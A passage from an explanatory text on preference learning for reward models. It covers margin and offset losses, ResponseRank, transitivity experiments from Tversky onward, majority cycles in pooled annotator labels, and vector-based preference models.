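Feng and colleagues also developed a way to select queries that are informative and easy. They tested the method on benchmarks in which robots learn to move or manipulate objects, and report that it learned faster than earlier methods, with easier queries. They see the most promise in control tasks where the strength of a preference affects which action has the best expected outcome.

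Comparing pairs is harder with text, because a labeler would have to read four responses to give one preference. Ease of judgment is also closer to the labeler's confidence than to how much better the preferred response is. Most people would find the pair with the typo easier to judge than the pair about medicines, so the inequality above would give the typo pair the larger reward gap.

### Margins, offsets and targets

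For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues added strength to the Bradley-Terry loss by subtracting a margin $m$ from the reward gap:

$$L = -\log\sigma(d - m).$$

Stronger grades receive larger margins. Suppose "slightly better" has a margin of 1, "much better" has a margin of 3, and the model currently gives both pairs a gap of 1. The losses are

$$-\log\sigma(1 - 1) = 0.69, \qquad -\log\sigma(1 - 3) = 2.13,$$

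compared with 0.31 for either pair without a margin. The model is therefore under much more pressure to widen the gap on the "much better" pair. Meta later dropped the margin for Llama 3.

An alternative is to convert each grade into a target probability, such as 75% for "slightly better" and 95% for "much better", and use that probability as a soft label in training. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart.

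| Grade and loss | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either grade, ordinary loss | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Slightly better, margin 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Much better, margin 3 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Slightly better, target 75% | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Much better, target 95% | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

A margin always widens the gap between the two responses' scores, even when the annotator called one only slightly better, whereas a target narrows the gap once it grows too large.

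Margins also make the fitted gap larger than the log odds that annotators pick the better response. If annotators judge a pair many times, pick the better response 75% of the time, and always mark the winner as slightly better, the log odds are 1.10, but the margin loss is minimized at a gap of 1.78. If they pick the better response 95% of the time and always mark the winner as much better, the log odds are 2.94, but the fitted gap is 5.89. With $\beta = 0.5$, training would then multiply the odds of the better response by about 130,000 instead of 360. The margin loss has the same form as the loss for wins in the Rao-Kupper model, but that model also includes tied pairs, which reduce the gaps.

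Amini and colleagues brought margins to DPO under the name *offset*. They set

$$m = \alpha \log\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ controls the strength of the effect, and used $\alpha = 1$ in their main experiments. On a seven-point scale, a lead of one point gives an offset of 0, the same as ordinary DPO, and a lead of four points gives 1.39.

When the scores differ by less than 1, the offset is negative. At the start of training, when every gap is zero, a score difference of $s$ gives a push of $s/(1+s)$. A difference of 0.1 therefore gives a push of only 0.09, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO. So the method can help by giving less weight to close pairs as well as by giving more weight to clear ones.

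This probably mattered in two of the three experiments, where automatic classifiers supplied the scores. The researchers trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and GPT-Neo to produce less toxic text, using 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. They then picked out the models that no other model beat on both reward and closeness to the reference model. Between 57% and 100% of these were trained with offsets, depending on the task and the amount of data.

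The third experiment used people's seven-point ratings of summaries. GPT-4 compared summaries from the model trained with offsets with summaries from ordinary DPO, using 100 prompts at each of five levels of sampling randomness. The model trained with offsets won 48 to 62% of the comparisons, depending on the level, and about 54% on average. With 100 prompts per level, only the 62% is clearly above an even split, so the benefit from human ratings was much less certain than the benefit from classifier scores.

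### Selecting pairs by their estimated gap

Developers can also estimate preference strength without asking annotators. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) is the source of the ten reward models that Liu, Ge and Zhu cited, all trained on the same comparisons in different random orders. The further the models, on average, scored the chosen response above the rejected one, the more often GPT-4 agreed with the human label.

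A large gap can also favour the rejected response. In one pair, the prompt asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the chosen response was "That's a tough one." The models gave this pair an average gap of −5.86 with a standard deviation of only 0.75, which suggests a mistaken label. In another pair, the prompt asked for a singer's home address, and the average gap was 9.16 in favour of the chosen response.

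Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, propose training only on pairs with a large estimated gap, whichever response it favours. Their argument compares the loss for a single label with the loss that the true choice probability $p$ would give. When the more popular response wins, the two losses differ by

$$(1-p)\,d.$$

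Lin and colleagues conclude that the error is smallest when $p$ is high and varies little between pairs. They treat $p$ and $d$ as unrelated, but under Bradley-Terry $p = \sigma(d)$, so the error for a single pair is zero at $d = 0$, largest at about $d = 1.3$, and small again when $d$ is large.

The effect of each label on the scores during training supports their conclusion better. A recorded win pushes the two scores apart by $1-p$ more than the true probability $p$ would, and this excess is largest for evenly matched pairs. Opposite labels on similar pairs cancel the excess on average, so keeping close pairs adds noise to the training but no systematic error.

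To test whether the estimated gap reflects choice probability, the researchers had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's data 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs and matched the original label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it gave the same answer every time on more than half of pairs and matched the label 83% of the time. The reward model had trained on these labels, so a mistaken label could itself have shrunk a pair's gap, which would help explain why agreement with the labels fell below chance for the closest pairs.

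Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved both the trained language models and the reward models' "calibrated accuracy". Calibrated accuracy averages the probabilities implied by a reward model's own gaps, so it also rises when the model becomes overconfident. Zhang and colleagues found that small gaps did not identify the pairs on which people held strong opposing preferences, so filtering by the gap can keep many of those pairs.

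### When annotators use the scale differently

Grades are hard to compare between people. Two annotators may see the same differences, but one may use "much better" for a tenth of their choices and the other for six tenths. If "much better" gets a margin of 3 and every other choice gets 1, their average margins are 1.2 and 2.2, so the second annotator has more influence on the reward model for no good reason. Response times have the same problem because some people are slower than others.

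*ResponseRank* answers this objection by comparing strength only within groups, such as the choices of one annotator. It assumes that an annotator's "much better" choices are usually stronger than their "slightly better" ones, but assumes nothing about how strong either is. When response times are the signal, it ranks faster choices as stronger than slower ones.

The loss uses the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by applying Luce's rule repeatedly: first to choose the top item, then the next from those left. Here the items are comparisons, and the score of each is the reward gap between its winner and loser. An extra item with a fixed score of 0 always comes last, which pushes every gap above zero. For one stronger and one weaker preference, with gaps $d_1$ and $d_2$, the probability of the recorded ranking is

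$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1} + e^{d_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2} + 1}.$$

The loss is 0.48 if the gaps are 3 and 1, and 2.22 if the model has them the wrong way round. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is 0.36 in both cases, because it depends only on which option won each comparison. A comparison that is alone in its group has the ordinary loss.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated choices and response times. Each of the 100 runs used 50 training comparisons, split into five groups representing annotators of different speeds. The table gives the accuracy on new comparisons.

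| Simulated choices and times | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank within groups | ResponseRank with groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Independent noise in choices and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

When the researchers pooled the groups, using the response times gave worse results than ignoring them. When they gave every group the same speed, pooling did about as well as keeping the groups separate. The simulation therefore supports the reply to the objection, although the gain was smallest under the drift-diffusion model, which has the most basis in psychology.

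The second test used real annotators' labels from MultiPref. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a reward model, using one randomly chosen label per pair, and repeated this 30 times. They then scored each model on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

| Strength signal | Comparisons ranked within | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | | 52.6% |
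| Random order | | 47.7% |
| Response time | Annotator and text length | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | Annotator | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | Whole dataset | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than a random order. The recorded times also included answering questions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and writing reasons for the choice, which may have hidden the time spent deciding. A simpler task might give a clearer signal.

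Training on stated strength raised the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. "Slight" preferences outnumbered "clear" ones, so a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one of a different strength and contributed only the ordinary loss.

Agreement raised the score by 3 points and matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But it needs four labels per pair, so it used about 2.8 times as many labels in total. Some of the gain may come from the extra labels rather than the ranking. The measure also combines how clear each preference is with how far the labels agree. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as ½, subtracts preferences for the other response, and divides by four. Four slight preferences for a response therefore score 0.5, the same as three clear preferences for it and one against.

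A third set of experiments covered three simulated robots and a driving task, with preference strength taken from the tasks' own rewards. The trained policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

Comparing strength within each person has not yet shown a clear benefit with real annotators. An annotator's standards can still shift during a long session, and a group with few comparisons leaves little to rank. Developers could measure how differently annotators use the scale by having them all grade the same set of pairs, then repeat some of those pairs later to check whether anyone's standards had shifted.

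## Cycles in one person's choices

If an annotator picks answer A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can fit all three choices, however strongly the annotator feels about each pair. The annotator's preferences may really be circular, or the annotator may find the three answers about equally good and guess. Telling these apart requires knowing how often guessing produces cycles, and what repeated choices look like when a person does have a ranking.

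### Transitivity for choice probabilities

People do not always repeat a choice, so psychologists restate transitivity in terms of probabilities. If an annotator picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, *stochastic transitivity* sets a minimum for how often they pick A over C. The last column of the table assumes that the first two rates are 80% and 60%.

| Condition | Requirement for picking A over C | Example |
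|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least half the time | At least 50% |
| Moderate | At least the lower of the two rates | At least 60% |
| Strong | At least the higher of the two rates | At least 80% |
| Bradley-Terry | The odds for the two pairs multiply | Exactly 86% |

Bradley-Terry implies all three conditions. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. Neither of those is negative, so the gap between A and C is at least as large as either, and a larger gap means a higher choice rate. But choices can meet all three conditions without fitting Bradley-Terry, as with the earlier annotator who picked A over B, B over C and A over C 75% of the time each.

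Choices can easily violate the strong condition without forming a cycle. For example, the earlier choices involving a recipe with a missing quantity violate the strong condition but satisfy the moderate one. Only a violation of the weak condition means that the person's majority choices form a cycle.

### How many cycles come from noise

An annotator who compares three responses in pairs, without ties, can answer in eight ways, two of which are cycles. Flipping a coin for every pair therefore produces a cycle 25% of the time. Small differences in quality hardly lower this rate. The table uses the Bradley-Terry model with three responses spaced evenly in reward.

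| Reward gap between neighbours | Better neighbour chosen | Best chosen over worst | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.405 | 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 90% | 11% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 3% |

A dataset in which a fifth of all triples are cyclic may thus come entirely from annotators whose preferences fit one ranking.

The direction of the cycles is more informative. Let $d_1$ be the reward gap between A and B, and $d_2$ the gap between B and C. Dividing the probability of one cycle by the probability of the opposite one gives

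$$\frac{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A)}{P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)} = e^{d_1}\, e^{d_2}\, e^{-(d_1+d_2)} = 1.$$

Under Bradley-Terry, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely whatever the scores are. With a spacing of 0.405 between adjacent scores, each occurs 11% of the time. If one direction turns up much more often than the other, Bradley-Terry is wrong for those choices.

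Someone who has a ranking can still produce one cycle more often than its reverse through ordinary mistakes, as the psychologist Michael Birnbaum (2021) points out in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*. Suppose someone ranks A above B above C and gives the wrong answer 20% of the time on every pair. The cycle that needs one mistake, on A against C, has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. The reverse cycle needs two mistakes and has probability 3.2%. The Bradley-Terry model rules out this imbalance because it predicts the fewest mistakes on the pair with the widest gap. But people who misread a question or press the wrong button may do so just as often on easy pairs.

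### A rule that goes in circles

Some ways of choosing produce cycles without any mistakes. Suppose three answers to a history question differ in accuracy and tone:

| Answer | Factual errors | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Warm |
| B | 2 | Neutral |
| C | 1 | Curt |

Suppose an annotator cares most about accuracy but ignores a difference of one error and chooses by tone instead. Response A has the best tone and C the worst, but A has one more error than B, and B has one more than C. The annotator picks A over B and B over C for tone, but picks C over A because A has two more errors. If they follow this rule on 90% of judgments and do the opposite on the rest, independently each time, this cycle appears in 73% of such triples and the reverse cycle in 0.1%.

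Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. A person following it compares options on the most important attribute and turns to the next one only if the difference is below a threshold like Luce's. His example was an employer who hires the more intelligent of two candidates, but hires the more experienced one if their test scores are within three points of each other. This rule seems sensible because the scores are imprecise.

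The annotator need not ignore anything for a cycle to occur. In Tversky's more general *additive difference model*, a person compares two options on one attribute at a time and adds up the results. They pick the first option if

$$\sum_k \phi_k(\Delta_k) > 0,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the first option's lead on attribute $k$ and the function $\phi_k$ states how much a lead of that size counts. Suppose one error fewer counts for 1 and two errors fewer count for 4, while each step in tone counts for 1.5. Tone then wins the two close comparisons by 1.5 to 1, and accuracy wins the third by 4 to 3. The cycle is the same as before, although the annotator weighed both attributes every time.

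If every $\phi_k$ multiplies the lead by a fixed weight, the sum is a difference between two scores and no cycle can occur. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only case in which the model guarantees transitivity. With two attributes, transitivity requires the two functions to have the same shape, apart from a change of units.

Tversky expected people to score each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time, and to compare options attribute by attribute when they see the attributes one at a time. By that reasoning, cycles are more likely when an annotation form asks which answer is more accurate and which is clearer before asking which is better. Ratings of single responses cannot form a cycle, because numbers have an order.

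A cycle could also mislead developers who update a model in small steps. Tversky describes a car buyer who starts with a plain $2,089 car and adds power steering, a radio and power brakes, since each costs little compared with the car. Once the price reaches $2,593, the buyer would rather have the plain car. Similarly, each update could make a model a little warmer and add one more factual error. Annotators could prefer every version to the one before it, yet prefer the original to the latest version.

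### Tversky's experiments

Tversky tested whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are. He used five gambles, each of which gave a chance to win a sum of money and otherwise paid nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
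| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to see. Tversky predicted that some people would pick the gamble with the larger prize when the two gambles were neighbours, and the one with the better chance when they were far apart.

He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates on the four neighbouring pairs and the pair of a and e, three times each. Eight showed the predicted tendency, and he invited only them to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions they judged all ten pairs 20 times each, mixed with other gambles that made it harder to remember earlier answers. They had to choose every time, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

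The table shows how often the first participant picked the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column.

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | | | | 85% |

This student clearly favoured the larger prize in each neighbouring pair from a to e, but picked e over a in 85% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those four pairs alone would predict that the student picks a over e in 99.7% of comparisons.

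Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and the violation was significant for five of them by Tversky's test. The screening does not undermine this result, because the main experiment used new choices, but it does mean that the experiment cannot show how common cycles are.

The cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students the screening test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the tendency with the original set, but only six did when he doubled the steps between the chances of winning, and eight when he made the steps between the prizes smaller.

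In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He selected 15 of 36 students and designed new applicants around each student's apparent threshold. Cycles made up 30.7% of all triples. The best-fitting probabilities that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity would produce 19.9%, and the threshold rule would produce 30.2%. Coin flips would produce 25%, so the total alone would be weak evidence, but the cycles came from students who chose quite consistently on the widest gaps.

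None of the students in the second experiment had realised that their choices formed cycles. When shown the record, one student said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the threshold rule reasonable once Tversky explained it.

### A different ranking each time

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity while having a transitive ranking at every moment. They imagine an academic who meets a student three days a week. Each time, the student offers two of three meeting places, and the academic picks the one nearer to that day's classroom. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday and C, A, B on Friday. Over many weeks, the academic picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. An annotator who thinks mainly of accuracy on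 one occasion, brevity on another and tone on a third could produce the same proportions.

A mixture of rankings cannot produce every pattern, however. In any ranking that puts A above B and B above C, A is also above C. The probabilities must therefore satisfy the *triangle inequality*

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1.$$

The academic's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. If someone picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, a mixture of rankings requires them to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If they do so only 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings fits, even though their majority choices contain no cycle. For forced choices among up to five options, a mixture of rankings fits if and only if the choice rates satisfy every such inequality, of which there are 20 for five options.

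Tversky's first participant picked a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time. If these choices came from a mixture of transitive rankings, the participant would pick a over e at least 30% of the time, or in 6 of 20 choices. The participant did so in only 3 (15%). Regenwetter and colleagues found that chance could explain this participant's violations. Six of the eight participants broke at least one inequality of this kind, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin.

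They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. Each student judged every pair 20 times in three sets of five gambles: Tversky's, with the prizes raised for inflation; a set with equal expected values; and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. On Tversky's gambles, four students violated an inequality, one of them significantly. The same student had a significant violation on the second set, and nobody had one on the third. Two significant results in 54 tests is about what a 5% false-positive rate would produce. In simulations, the test rejected the mixture model for 77% of randomly chosen patterns that violated it, so it should have detected many large violations.

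The experiment also confirms that the number of cycles is a poor measure. One student's choices among Tversky's gambles formed 42 cycles in 200 triples but violated none of the inequalities, while the choices of the only student with a significant violation formed just 29 cycles.

Recent models of random choice show other ways that rankings without cycles can produce cyclic choices. In the dual-system model of Masatlioglu and Vu, a person sometimes picks the best option and otherwise follows Luce's rule. Suppose an annotator deliberates 20% of the time, ranking A above B above C, and otherwise judges intuitively, with Luce weights of 4 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C. They pick A over B 52% of the time, B over C 52% of the time and C over A 55% of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, even though deliberation and intuition each rank the answers without one, in opposite orders.

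Differences between people can have a similar effect on pooled data. In one experiment on snacks, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the last figure to be at least 84%. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows that four groups of people, each with a fixed ranking, reproduce all three figures exactly. About 39% of people rank fruit snacks first, and most of the rest rank KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks third. Si developed a test that allows for such differences and found that they were enough to explain the violations in this experiment and in one on the similarity of images.

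### Proportions can hide real cycles

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a reply to Regenwetter and colleagues, argues that their test can also miss real intransitivity. Suppose a person judges all three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they make the opposite choices. Every round contains a cycle, but the choice rates are nearly the same as the academic's and satisfy the inequality. Only the pattern of choices within each round can show whether the person had a ranking at the time.

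He also questions the assumption that choices are independent draws from a fixed mixture. For 15 of the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' data, choices in two rounds were less similar the further apart the rounds were, which suggests that their preferences drifted.

Birnbaum instead asks each question twice within a short session and assumes that true preferences don't change during it. If someone makes a mistake with probability $e$ each time, their two answers differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a reversal rate of 18% implies a 10% error rate. With an error rate for each pair, one can estimate how often the true preferences formed a ranking and how often they formed a cycle.

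Birnbaum and a colleague applied this method to 327 people who chose among gambles like Tversky's, and estimated that about 1% had truly cyclic preferences on the triple they analysed. Birnbaum therefore agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that there is little evidence for the kind of cycle Tversky reported, though he suspects that a few of Tversky's participants had one.

Other gambles produce more cycles. Birnbaum's 2021 experiment used sets of three gambles like the one below, where each colour of marble is equally likely and one draw determines the outcome of all three.

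| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

Gamble X pays more than gamble Y on two colours out of three, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Anyone who follows the rule of always picking the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Each participant made every choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. After Birnbaum excluded two people who answered almost at random, 7 of the remaining 22 showed significant cycles at least part of the time, some of them in the opposite direction to the one this rule produces. For 20 of the 22, the most frequent pattern was transitive, and only one person followed the rule throughout.

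Overall choice rates can hide cycles, as they did for one of the seven participants. For most of the experiment, this participant's choices varied, and many fitted a ranking. In the last eight sessions, they made the same cyclic choices every time in all four sets of gambles. Yet their overall choice rates satisfied the triangle inequality in every set.

### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still disagree about Tversky's eight participants, partly because they test different conditions and partly because the statistics are difficult. Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's significance test in 1985. In 2014, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober used Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews both analyses and adds a new one.

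| Analysis | Violated weak stochastic transitivity | Did not fit a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 5 of 8 | |
| Iverson and Falmagne | 1 of 8 | |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | | 1 of 8 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Ranyard and colleagues | 3 of 8 | |

Researchers also disagree about whether Tversky's pattern replicates. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, report that recent studies did not reproduce it, while Ranyard and colleagues count several successful replications. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed the original data together with four later versions of the experiment, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues, and compared a threshold model with a version of the additive difference model. For two thirds of the participants about whom the models made a prediction, the best-fitting model was one that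 predicts violations of weak stochastic transitivity.

Birnbaum had objected to an earlier study by the same group, arguing that a mixture of rankings can also violate weak stochastic transitivity. He also doubts that people compare gambles one attribute at a time. In one of his tests, both gambles had the same chance of paying their higher prize, so a person who compares attributes separately should ignore that chance. When the chance was 5%, 95% of people took the gamble with the smaller spread of prizes, but only 7% did when the chance was 95%. Birnbaum suggests instead that any cycles in Tversky's experiment arose because two discs with slightly different black areas looked the same.

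This evidence supports the claim that some people make cyclic choices some of the time, particularly among options that a researcher designed to produce cycles. It does not support the broader claim that people have cyclic preferences. An alignment paper that cites Tversky for anything broader is relying on eight selected students, five gambles and a result that later analyses weakened and partly restored. His gambles also had only two attributes, one deliberately hard to read, while two answers from a language model can differ in dozens of ways.

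Critics of Bradley-Terry don't need the broader claim, because a scalar reward fails to fit the academic's choices just as it fails to fit a true cycle. But the remedy depends on the cause. If annotators switch between criteria, developers can record which criterion applied, and a separate scalar reward for each may be enough. If an annotator's preferences are cyclic under a single criterion, no scalar reward for that criterion will fit them.

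### Testing annotators for cycles

Ordinary preference data cannot show which of these is more common, because neither single pairs nor rankings can reveal a cycle. To detect one, the same annotator has to judge all three pairs, spread among other items and with the side on which each option appears varied.

Developers could build the triples like the three history answers, so that the threshold rule predicts the direction of any cycle. In 100 triples of nearly equal responses, noise alone would produce about 22 cycles, 11 in each direction. If the rule determined the choices in a fifth of the triples and noise determined the rest, there would be about 29 cycles in the predicted direction and 9 in the other.

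Asking every question twice in the session would help distinguish cyclic preferences from mistakes. With a 20% error rate on each pair, an annotator who has a ranking shows the more likely of the two possible cycles in both rounds less than 2% of the time. An annotator with cyclic preferences shows their own cycle in both rounds 26% of the time.

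## Cycles in pooled judgments and models that can represent them

Few people reliably make cyclic choices, but a dataset can contain a cycle even if no single annotator's judgments do. Suppose three annotators rank the chickpea recipes. Recipe A has four lines, B has ten and C fills a page.

| Annotator | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | A, B, C | Likes whatever is quickest to read |
| Eli | B, C, A | Needs the quantities and little else |
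| Fay | C, A, B | Wants either every detail or just the idea |

Dana and Fay prefer A to B, Dana and Eli prefer B to C, and Eli and Fay prefer C to A. Each vote is two to one, and together they form a cycle, called a *Condorcet cycle* or majority cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

The cycle depends on Fay's preferences. If all three annotators had an ideal length in mind and liked a recipe less the further it was from that ideal, majority votes could not form a cycle.

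### A cycle that looks like indifference

If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry gives the recipes equal scores, as it does for a single annotator's balanced cycle. The majority preferences then look like indifference.

If the pairs are not equally common, the fitted model produces a ranking that nobody's preferences explain. Suppose the dataset contains A against B three times as often as each of the other pairs, still with two-to-one votes. The best fit puts A above C and C above B, with a gap of 0.39 between A and B. With $\beta = 0.1$, training would multiply the odds of A against B by about 47. If the developers had sampled B against C more often instead, B would have come first.

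If each person has their own ranking of the options, the three choice rates around a cycle cannot all exceed two thirds, by the triangle inequality. Differences between people alone therefore could not explain pooled labels in which all three rates were 75%.

### How the odds change with more responses

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how likely majority cycles are when a prompt has many responses. They require only that a reward model give a higher score to the response that a majority prefers in each pair. They prove that, when no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

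Their probability results assume that:

- each annotator has a strict ranking of all $n$ responses;
- the annotators draw their rankings independently, either with every ranking equally likely or by applying Luce's rule repeatedly;
- the number of annotators, $m$, is at least three and stays fixed as $n$ grows, and the weights in Luce's rule stay between two fixed positive bounds.

Under these assumptions,

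$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so a cycle somewhere among the responses soon becomes almost certain. With only three responses it is uncommon. If three annotators draw their rankings at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%.

A cycle among mediocre responses may not matter if one response beats all the others. Liu, Long and colleagues call this a *Condorcet winning response*, meaning one that a majority prefers to each alternative. The probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to

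$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half the number of annotators, rounded up. With three annotators this is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many responses halve the chance. With a large panel it is close to $1/n$. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, had proved this rate for odd panels whose members draw rankings uniformly at random. The new proof extends it to Luce's rule, up to logarithmic factors. The chance of a majority winner still goes to zero if somewhat fewer than half of the annotators have arbitrary rankings.

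### Do real annotators fit the assumptions?

Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences, with high probability. Their own model of the annotators weakens this conclusion. If people draw rankings by Luce's rule with weights $\lambda_i$, the share of the whole population that prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j},$$

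which is the Bradley-Terry probability. A scalar reward therefore describes this population perfectly. The cycles appear only because a small panel votes on each pair, and some of its votes go against the population's preference by chance. If all the weights differ, a large enough panel voting on the same responses would show no cycle.

Such accidents are unavoidable because the weights are bounded. As more responses are added within a fixed range of quality, more of them are nearly equal. A Condorcet winner must win every vote, but even a clearly superior response will lose some. If 90% of people prefer it to each rival, it wins 97% of three-person majority votes, so it should lose about three votes against 100 rivals.

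The *impartial culture*, in which every ranking is equally likely, is even less realistic. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman describe it as a worst case in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. For three options, even slight systematic departures from the impartial culture make the probability of a cycle approach zero or one as the number of voters grows, more typically zero.

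In rankings from elections, sports and surveys, *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a majority winner, an option that beat every other, in 86% of its elections. A further 8% had an option that at least tied with every rival, so the remaining 6% must contain a cycle. About 96% of elections had a majority winner in datasets where the voters nearly agreed, but only 37% of the city rankings did. Another 28% of the city rankings had an option that at least tied with every rival, which leaves roughly a third with a cycle among the leading options.

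Small groups are more prone to cycles than large ones, and *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) cites evidence of this from real votes. In the simulations of *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016), random errors often created a cycle where none had existed, and with ten candidates, cycles nearly vanished once there were 10,000 voters. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) notes that there is too little research to know how common cycles are in elections, although researchers have found some in large elections.

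Human preference datasets usually have fewer voters per pair than any of these elections, so a cycle among single labels or three-person votes is weak evidence of a cycle in the population. Detecting a two-to-one preference with 80% power takes about 70 judgments of one pair, and a cycle involves at least three pairs.

### Disagreement without a cycle

People can disagree strongly without producing a majority cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank the recipes A, B, C and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Two people picked at random agree on a pair only 52% of the time, yet the majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. If equal shares of a population hold Dana's, Eli's and Fay's rankings, the majority preferences do form a cycle, but two people agree more often, 56% of the time. A low agreement rate is therefore not evidence of a majority cycle.

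Researchers have more often counted cycles in the answers of AI judges than in human judgments of responses. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers but tests only AI judges for transitivity.

| AI judge | Triples with a cycle |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of three-answer sets. A judge that follows Bradley-Terry has a ranking, but it would still produce cycles in about 5% of sets if neighbouring answers differed by a reward gap of 1.7, and in about 16% if they differed by 0.8. The rates alone therefore do not show that any of these judges lacks a ranking. However, the researchers used the setting that makes a model's answers least random and took the majority of three answers, so many of the cycles may be repeatable. Some could still come from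 the order in which the answers were shown, which affected Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 more than GPT-4o.

The number of violations a study finds also depends on how it defines them. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts a violation when a judge picks A over B and B over C but calls A and C a tie.

A Bradley-Terry fit may be good enough for ranking language models despite the cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared 20 models with one another, rather than each with a single baseline, and fitted Bradley-Terry to the results. The resulting ranking matched human votes on Chatbot Arena slightly better than the ranking from the baseline method did.

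### Two numbers for each response

A model can represent a cycle if it gives each response a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, call their version the *general preference model*. In its smallest form, response $i$ has the pair $(a_i, b_i)$, and the preference score for $i$ over $j$ is

$$s(i, j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

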